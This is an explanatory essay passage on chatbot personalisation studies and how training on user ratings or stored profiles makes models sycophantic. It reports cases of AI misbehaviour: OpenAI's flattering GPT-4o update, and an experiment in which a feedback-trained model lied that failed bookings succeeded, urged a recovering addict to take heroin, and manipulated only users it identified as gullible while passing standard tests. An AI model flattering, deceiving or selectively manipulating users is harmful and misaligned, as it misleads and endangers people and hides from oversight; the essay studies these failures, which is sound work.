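- The base model was Llama as Meta released it.
- The pooled model had further training on everybody's PRISM ratings, using ordinary DPO.
- The personalised model had further training on the same ratings using P-DPO, which places a learned prefix for each participant before the prompt.
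- The prompted model had no further training but received a description of the participant in words. For some people this gave only facts such as age, gender and employment, and for others it added GPT-4o's summary of their ratings and conversations. Some participants got a larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, in this role.

Each person held four conversations: one on any subject, and one each on their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw the four answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and picked the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

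| | Personalised | Pooled | Base | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked as the best first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to base | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly payment, relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. They preferred them on emotional wellbeing too, a subject PRISM had not covered.

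The gap between the personalised and pooled models is much smaller, at 1.46 rating points, compared with a standard deviation of about 22 for the unexplained variation in a person's ratings. The gap in first choices just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the gap in final rankings was not close to significant. In a model fitted to all the rankings, the personalised version has a 51% chance of beating the pooled one, with a 95% interval of 49% to 53%.

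Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis handles technical faults. These sometimes produced an error message instead of an answer, most often with the pooled model, and a fault on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for the faults statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped the faulty conversations, the gap was 0.90 points. It was 0.68 when they dropped every trial that contained a fault, and 0.41 when they dropped every participant who had met one. The standard error is 0.7 to 0.8 points, so none of these smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero. The gap in first choices is more robust to the same checks, so the personalised model may have a real but slight advantage.

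As in PReF's test, nobody tried the model with another person's profile, so even this advantage might come from other differences between P-DPO and DPO, such as the ten extra vectors in every user's input.

### Longer, warmer and more flattering

The fine-tuned models also wrote more. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick an answer by 1.57. On length alone, an answer 49 characters longer than the base model's should therefore have

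$$1.57^{0.49}\approx 1.25$$

times the odds. The actual figures for first choices were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one, so length could explain most of the pooled model's advantage and over half of the personalised model's. The same sum for the prompted model, 44 characters shorter than base, gives 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80. People may have rejected it for its brevity, whatever they thought of its attempts to suit them. These answers were only about 45 to 60 words long, so a preference for one more sentence isn't necessarily a bias.

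When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model. They take this as a sign that fitting a model to the individual does more than make its text longer. But the base model is the wrong comparison for that claim, because the personalised model also had all the training that the pooled model had.

They then had GPT-5.4 score the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models together scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy, defined in the instructions as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. They also scored 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which meant presenting themselves more as a friend than a tool, and 0.46 higher on specificity. The fine-tuned group includes the pooled model, so these increases come from training on ratings and cannot be attributed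 to personalisation.

Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each trait. With length and the other traits held constant, one more point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, one of sycophancy with 2.3 and one of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these figures by the increase in each trait suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to the fine-tuned models' ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These are correlations, though, and Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's trait scores only against further runs of the same grader, which shows that the scores are repeatable but not that they are accurate. The personalised model had the highest average sycophancy score, a modest 3.1 out of 10.

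### What simulated users get wrong

In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o simulated each participant. It was given the person's demographics, their description of their values and what they had written about how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues measured how consistent each participant's judgements were. They turned the participant's ratings of four conversations into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that participant had given the same conversations.

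| | Same favourite | Same order for two models |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings and ranking | 68.8% | about 79% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

People named a different favourite in almost a third of trials, even though they made both judgements in the same sitting. A single rating is therefore a noisy measure of taste, at least when the answers are this similar.

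GPT-4o did far worse than that. Always guessing that the personalised model was the favourite would have been right about 31% of the time, so when the simulated users held their own conversations, their choices revealed almost nothing about individual preferences beyond which model was popular. Yet they ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants. The simulated users that read real conversations produced nearly the same ranking, but they swapped the top two models, which reversed the only result about personalisation.

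Part of the problem was the order in which the models were presented. The simulated users who held conversations ranked the first model in their context highest in 44.9% of trials and the last model highest in 7.2%, while for real people the figure was close to 25% for every position. In the simulated conversations, GPT-4o favoured perennial debates such as universal basic income and remote work, whereas real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. The simulated users were also much more sycophantic towards the chatbot, scoring 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for real users.

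That changed how the chatbots behaved. When a real user became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same on the next turn, whereas with simulated users it became less sycophantic. A developer who tested only on simulated users would miss the escalation that occurred with real ones.

So a simulation may be good enough to choose one model for everyone, but it is a poor test of personalisation, which depends on the individual differences that GPT-4o failed to reproduce. The language results in the papers that introduced VPL, SPL, COPE and PAHF come from simulated users. They show that a method can recover tastes that researchers have written into a simulation, but not that people have such tastes or would notice the improvement. They are still useful, because a method that fails in simulation is unlikely to work on people. Kirk and colleagues add that they tested a common but fairly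 simple kind of simulation and that newer ones may do better.

### The effect of disagreement

Results also depend on how much the users in a dataset disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Two of the datasets have simulated users. P-SOUPS gives them opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style, while PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of people. The third dataset contains the choices of the five busiest workers in Reddit TLDR. The table shows the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly when trained on the most data. The last row is a model by Li and colleagues that works on the same principle as P-DPO.

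| | P-SOUPS, simulated | PersonalLLM, simulated | Reddit TLDR, real workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any users disagreed | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| One pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One model, with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues' model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report that methods can differ by 36% when users strongly disagree. That figure is the gap in the P-SOUPS column between the best method's 86% and another method's 50%, which is no better than guessing. The users in that test were designed to contradict one another. On the real workers, the best method beat the pooled model by four points, and separate models did slightly worse than the pooled one. Each of these workers agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalise.

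Averages can also hide which users gain most. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, while a separate model for this user predicted 71%. Li and colleagues' model, the best on average, predicted 57%.

New users are also a difficulty, because most of these methods need training for each person. Dong and colleagues had the most success with Group Preference Optimization, which trains a small network on many users to predict a new user's choices from examples. On PersonalLLM, it scored 83% from 30 comparisons, while the pooled model scored 74%. But on the Reddit workers, it scored 59% with the full training data, below the pooled model's 64%.

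Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment. They measured this with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, for example a refusal to help with something dangerous. They started from a reward model that got 92% of the safety items right and trained it further on each dataset. On P-SOUPS, where safety accuracy fell most, separate models for each user dropped to 82%, while the pooled model and the one with user IDs both dropped to 70%. Pooling therefore did more harm than personalising, perhaps because a single model learns very little from contradictory comparisons while losing what it had already learned. The test covers only reward models, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with them would give a dangerous answer.

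### Human judges of text profiles

The prompted model did poorly with PRISM's participants, but it was an 8-billion-parameter Llama with an untuned prompt, so its results are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, which are far more capable. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study started from 550 real conversations by 50 people, and paid annotators checked each step from conversation to personalised answer.

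The first step was to extract lasting facts about the user. Annotators found problems with 22% more of the facts from real conversations than from synthetic ones. The most common fault among the doubtful facts was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French. In another case, the facts extracted about a user included five years of marketing experience, which came from a fictional cover letter.

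Next, the models had to mark which facts were relevant to a new request. Annotators marked about 20%, and the models marked 40% to 60%. One model marked the user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so comparing several models' answers would not have exposed the problem.

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues removed these errors by giving the models only the facts that most annotators had called relevant. Annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than a generic answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, but personalisation made the answers from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, worse.

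Language models that judged the same answers gave higher scores than people did. Several open models preferred answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning", although this mattered little to the annotators. The best automatic judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, so another annotator might not have done much better than the judge.

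This low agreement points to the main weakness of the design, which is that three annotators judged answers meant for 50 strangers. They could tell that a reference to someone's job was forced, but not whether that person would have welcomed it. Kirk and colleagues asked the users themselves, so their experiment is the better guide to what users prefer, even though its models were weaker.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

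At the end of their session, PRISM's returning participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot for usefulness, comfort and control. Averaged over the three, the scores out of 100 were:

| What the chatbot learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
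| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately supplies the information, and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74.2 and the passive ones 52.5. Chat history, the basis of memory in today's assistants, scored 71 for usefulness but 58 for leaving the user in control.

These participants had just spent most of an hour rating chatbots for pay, so they may like ratings more than most people do. People who approve of ratings also don't always give them, and Google's developers rated few of their assistant's messages. But the passive alternatives are unpopular and also predict preferences poorly. The model that participants wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the favourite they named in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

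### Why fitting the individual added so little

A model trained on the pooled ratings of PRISM's participants did almost as well as the personalised one. Kirk and colleagues had expected pooling to make the model worse for each participant, and participants did often ask for contradictory things. Perhaps people still mostly want the same things from a chatbot. Eldagla and colleagues' null result, which rests on far more data per person, supports this explanation.

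The method and the data could also have been too weak to detect real differences. Forty-six ratings is a lot to ask of a user, but Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO with about 2,300 comparisons per worker. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the related reward model predicted only 55% of P-SOUPS choices correctly after 1,000 training comparisons, while separate models predicted 74%. It needed ten times as many comparisons to overtake them. PRISM's users also rated answers from 2023 models instructed to stay under 50 words, so the answers had little room to differ in depth or structure. PReF's volunteers clearly preferred the personalised answers, but they chose between texts written in deliberately different styles.

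The age of the ratings is probably a smaller problem. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still represented their preferences. However, general principles may last longer than tastes in particular answers, and the share of participants who used language models daily had since risen from 5% to 32%.

Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through their prompts. Someone who writes a terse, technical question reveals something about the answer they want, and a model trained on many people's ratings can learn to respond to that. Users could then differ widely and still gain little from a stored profile, because much of what it contains would be evident from the question.

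A small average preference may also hide a few users who benefit greatly. If 39 users in 40 had no preference and the other picked the personalised model 90% of the time, that model would win 51% of comparisons overall. Four trials per person would be too few to identify that user.

The evidence tends to suggest that people's preferences for ordinary chatbot answers differ less than proponents of personalisation assume. But Eldagla and colleagues relied on one general-purpose reward model, and Kirk and colleagues tested only one method on one small model. A more decisive experiment would collect several hundred ratings from each participant, on answers that differ in substance as well as style, and then have each person compare a model fitted to them with one fitted to a stranger.

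## How training on ratings can teach a model to agree

In PRISM-X, the models trained on people's ratings were more sycophantic than the others. How worrying this is depends on what counts as sycophancy, since a model should agree with a user who is right.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use essentially this definition in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They first check whether the user's claim is correct and then look at how the model responded, because "yes, that's right" can be helpful or sycophantic depending on the claim.

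### Where agreement becomes sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 and asks for a paragraph about the effects. It actually fell in 1989. A model is sycophantic if it confirms the user's date or writes the paragraph as if 1991 were correct, without comment. If the user had written 1989, agreeing would be correct. A model can also be warm without being sycophantic, for example by thanking the user for an interesting question while correcting the date.

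A model may also repeat the wrong date because it can't produce the right one. To rule this out, researchers ask the same question without the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, chose poems that each model could attribute correctly, then named the wrong poet when asking for an analysis. The models often repeated the mistake.

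A contested moral view is harder because the model has no fact to look up. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rules for claims based on values, a model told by a user that eating meat is wrong should engage respectfully without endorsing or challenging the view. It can help the user write the best possible case for vegetarianism, because text written on someone's behalf is not the model's own endorsement. But if it tells this user that the arguments for eating meat are weak, and tells a cattle farmer that they are strong, it is being sycophantic to both. This is viewpoint mirroring, which means answering from the user's own political or moral standpoint without being asked to. Either answer might look reasonable on its own, so a tester has to compare the two.

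A user's preference for blunt prose is a matter of taste, and a model is right to follow it. The preference covers how the model says things, so the model should tell this user bluntly that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. But a user who claims that blunt prose will comfort a grieving friend is predicting how someone else will react, and may be wrong.

A model can adapt to a person without being sycophantic. For personal advice, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that models consider how users see themselves and still offer constructive guidance.

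### From ten choices to a model that agrees

Suppose a user compares ten pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer agrees with something the user said and the other disagrees, and they are otherwise alike. The user picks the agreeing answer eight times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weight on agreement is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln(8/2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1.39/β). If the starting model agrees half the time, then at β = 1 the odds become 4 to 1 and the model agrees 80% of the time, as often as the user chose agreement. At β = 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1 and the model agrees 94% of the time, so the user gets disagreement in only one answer out of 17, despite having preferred it in one pair out of five.

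A user who doesn't like flattery could make the same choices. If the user was right in eight of the ten pairs and picked the accurate answer every time, the weight on agreement would still be 1.39, and the model would go on agreeing when the user was wrong.

If the reward model also scores accuracy, the policy agrees with mistaken users less often. Fitting both weights to those ten choices, with the penalty of β = 1 used earlier for PReF, gives 1.50 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement. A policy then trained at β = 1 agrees with a mistaken user 26% of the time, compared with 71% when agreement is the only feature in the same penalised fit. The weight on agreement is still higher than it should be, and the accuracy score has to come from a source other than the user's ratings.

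Pooled and personal training treat these habits differently. Suppose that half of all users choose agreement eight times in ten, while the other half enjoy an argument and choose it three times in ten. Starting from an even split, with β = 0.5, the trained models agree this often:

| | User who picks agreement 80% of the time | User who picks agreement 30% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
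| Pooled training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Training on each user's own ratings | 94% | 16% | 55% |

Personalised training slightly lowers average agreement, so a test that measured only the average would show an improvement. But the users who most like agreement get far more of it.

Ten choices can also mislead. About 5.5% of users with no preference either way would pick the agreeing answer at least eight times out of ten by chance. Training a personal model on those choices would make it agree nearly always, whereas in a large pool such chance results mostly cancel out.

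### What the theory proves

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. They use a narrower measure than the definition above, namely how often the model agrees with a false belief that the prompt expresses. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let M₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) among those answers, and M₀ the same average among the answers that don't agree. Then

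$$\text{change in agreement}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1-M_0)}{pM_1+(1-p)M_0}$$

In the example with ten choices, p is 0.5. At β = 1, M₁ is 4 and M₀ is 1 (taking the reward for disagreement as zero), so agreement rises by 0.25 × 3/2.5 = 0.30, from 50% to 80%.

Agreement rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The size of the rise also depends on p(1 − p), which is small when the model rarely agrees with the false belief at first. If the model starts out agreeing 1% of the time, the same reward raises that only to about 4%. Training on ratings is therefore most dangerous on questions where the model already agrees with the false belief in some answers and not in others.

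A reward model can favour correction on average and still train a model to agree more. Suppose that every correction earns a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the remaining 1%, which are unusually charming, earn 6. Weak training at β = 2 lowers agreement from 50% to 42%. Stronger training at β = 1 raises it to 65%, because exp(6) is about 403 and the few charming answers dominate M₁, the average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers.

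Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to people's comparisons between answers that agree with the false belief and answers that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly and the data are unlimited, the agreeing answers earn a higher average reward precisely when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. If raters reward agreement with whoever is asking, a model trained on pooled ratings can learn to agree with everyone, even when both sides of a debate are equally common in the data.

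Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. As with the minimum-wage answer, a user who holds a misconception would mistake agreement for accuracy, whereas an independent rater may not share the misconception. If they are right, this is an argument against personalised training, because the user normally both writes the prompt and rates the answer.

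They did test how often existing reward models, which score answers without knowing the individual user, favour agreement. They took factual questions, added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each resulting prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

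In the theory, the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract β ln(M₁/M₀) from the reward for agreeing answers when that number is positive. In the example, the correction is 1.39, and sycophancy stays at 50%. The correction applies only when the user is wrong, so the system must be able to detect when that is the case.

### Whether people reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues' study is still the usual starting point on this question, although the five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old. All five were more positive about a text when the user said they liked it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

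"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human ratings could explain why models agree with users, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a logistic regression estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

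No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24, about a sixth of the 1.39 in the example. If the model initially agreed half the time, that weight would raise agreement to 62% at β = 0.5 and to 92% at β = 0.1. A mild preference can therefore have a large effect if training is strong enough and no other reward counteracts it.

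In practice, other rewards worked against the reward for agreeing. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so ratings were probably one of several causes.

In a test on 266 misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the plain corrections didn't explain the mistake. Corrections that did explain it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

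Crowd-workers who compared the sycophantic answers with the fuller corrections also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably on harder topics. They couldn't look anything up, and when they chose wrongly, a well-written falsehood may have persuaded them or they may already have shared the misconception. Because the workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, the experiment can't show how often people reward a model for agreeing with something they have said.

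Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the same question using three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena's votes, and the Community Alignment data from five countries. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of crowd-workers' choices, part of which Sharma and colleagues had used. A language model scored every answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

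| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Share won by the more agreeable answer, ignoring ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |

People favour agreeable answers only slightly. The 59% in the first two datasets corresponds to a weight of about 0.36, roughly a quarter of the weight in the example. These are raw counts, so they also include the effect of anything that tends to accompany agreement, such as a friendlier tone.

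The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For correct factual claims, they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that people generally reward flattery. They point out that training could still teach a model to agree too much if the model learns from correct claims that agreement is rewarded and applies this to incorrect ones. The same problem arises on a small scale with the user who was right in eight pairs out of ten.

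Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

This pattern fits the conjecture about people rating their own prompts, because Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as users of a personalised model would. But it still needs a proper test. The datasets differ in many other ways, and the group of invalid moral claims could contain little more than a hundred comparisons, in which case the margin of error would be about 13 points.

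These gaps are also averages over many people, so a gap of 1.5 points could include some users who strongly prefer agreement and others who dislike it. The earlier null result on personal weights, which came from the same Community Alignment data, is weak evidence that such differences are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the comparisons, so they did not measure how much sycophancy the gaps would produce.

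### When a language model does the rating

Developers can also have a language model rate the answers against written criteria, known as a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meant rubric could accidentally cause sycophancy. From thousands of values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite, with no mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

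They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers, and training favoured those that the judge scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric and 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The 2.95-point difference between the values and their opposites is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.34 points after ten steps. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at 6 points.

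Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions, so most values may be harmless. The experiment applied each rubric to every prompt, regardless of who wrote it. A personalised system could create the same problem for one person if it summarised their ratings as "values supportive answers" and had a language model judge new answers by that summary. The experiment didn't test this, but the wording of the summary probably matters.

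### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product involved pooled training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff had noticed a problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

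The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point higher than agreement, the thumbs score agreement 2 points higher, and the model starts out equally likely to do either. With β = 0.1 and the main reward alone, training produces a model that almost never agrees with a mistake. If the thumbs make up 40% of the total, the combined reward for agreement is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points higher, and the model agrees 88% of the time. OpenAI has not published the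 real values. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs.

OpenAI's tests missed the update's sycophancy partly because models did not have to pass a test for it before release. The update did well in general tests of behaviour and in a trial with a small group of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if people gave a thumbs-up to flattery, it would have improved the update's results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

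Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As part of the remedy, it also offered more personalisation, including a choice of personalities and ways to steer ChatGPT during a conversation. Choosing a personality lets users state what they want, which is safer than having the system infer it from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But users who can steer the model with feedback could also steer it back towards flattery.

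### Training that singles out susceptible users

A single model trained on all users' ratings can still treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and used a second language model to play the user and rate the conversations. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then trained the model on them using a method related to DPO that works with single ratings. They repeated this process over several rounds.

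When all the simulated users could be won over in harmful ways, the model learned to do so within a few rounds. It encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work. It told users that their booking had gone through when the booking system had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave good ratings. On political questions, it worked out the user's opinion from the wording and agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

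Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. A short history in the model's context described each user as either gullible or independent. After training, the model behaved well with the independent users and harmfully with the gullible ones. In one pair of tests, a man admits to shouting at his kitchen staff and his wife and asks for help with his anger. When the history described him as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes. With the gullible version, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

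The formula for the optimal policy explains why such a small minority was enough. It reweights the answers separately for each prompt x, which here includes the user's history. The answers to gullible users therefore depend on what those users reward, and their share of the population does not appear in the formula. In an online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of examples from gullible users probably matters more than their share. A company with millions of users would have plenty of examples even from a very small minority.

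Standard tests did not reveal the problem. On one of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% susceptible users, because the test questions didn't include a susceptible user's history. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up most of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

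When paid annotators rate a model's answers, the model usually has no information about the person who will rate each one, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Giving the model a user's history or profile removes this partial protection, because it can use the same information to learn which users reward flattery as well as which prefer short answers.

The experiment is limited because Williams and colleagues wrote susceptibility into the simulated users' instructions. The results show how training on such users' ratings affects a model, but not how often real people give such ratings. The histories also made gullible users easy to recognise, and in some follow-up tests with subtler clues the model had slightly more trouble telling them from other users. In PRISM-X, simulated users were also poor stand-ins for individuals.

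Williams and colleagues trained one model on everyone's feedback. If a model were trained separately on each person's ratings, those ratings would show what earned that person's approval, so the model would not need to recognise susceptible users. Ten ratings are probably too few to teach a model how to flatter from scratch. But in a system like PReF, a base reward function learned from other people's ratings could already measure flattery, and the user's ten ratings would only have to set its weight.

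## How a stored profile makes a model agree more

A model can come to agree more with one person without being trained on that person's ratings. Suppose a system has stored the note "supports a higher minimum wage" and the user asks whether rent control works. With the note in its context, the model may lean towards the answer that someone with those politics would like. Training on pooled ratings may already have given it a tendency to agree with users, and the note adds a clue about what this user wants to hear.

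In most tests of sycophancy, users state their opinion in the message itself. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with long-term memory, covers cases where the system retrieves the opinion from an earlier conversation for a new task. The user may have forgotten the remark, so they have little reason to suspect it slanted the answer. *PersistBench* (2026) divides such failures into three kinds: the model may echo a belief recorded in memory, flatter the user's self-image, or defer to expertise the user once claimed.

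Agreeing too readily is different from viewpoint mirroring. A model can assure someone that they handled a quarrel well without any information about them, but it can mirror their political views only if it has been given those views or can infer them.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* measured both in the same 38 people, all students at US colleges. For two weeks they asked a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models as context and asked for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and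 matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

In another condition, the models received a memory profile, which a language model had distilled from the same conversations.

| | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
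| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For Gemini, that means a rise from about 30% of answers to about 75%. (Strictly, the changes are regression estimates for users who are neither men nor liberals, but the adjustments for other users were not significant.)

A short profile had more effect than the conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the conversations did not. The researchers suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Two other results fit this explanation. How well a model understood a participant's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed. Some models also became more agreeable when the context held only unrelated chats about facts and writing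 tasks, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figures are less reliable than the rest because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the participants' conversations, which the researchers excluded.

### When the model can guess the user's politics

To measure mirroring, the same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each participant saw two explanations per topic, one written with their conversations in the model's context and one without, and rated how similar each was to their political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

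The conversations alone made no significant difference. The researchers also asked the models to guess each participant's politics, and the participants rated how accurate the guesses were. But when a participant rated the guess very accurate, the explanation written with their conversations scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude, and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini, than when the model declined to guess.

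A simple calculation shows why mirroring depends on the guess. Suppose a model argues for the side it believes the user to be on four times in five, and its belief about the user is right with probability q. It then argues for the user's real side with probability

$$0.8\,q+0.2\,(1-q).$$

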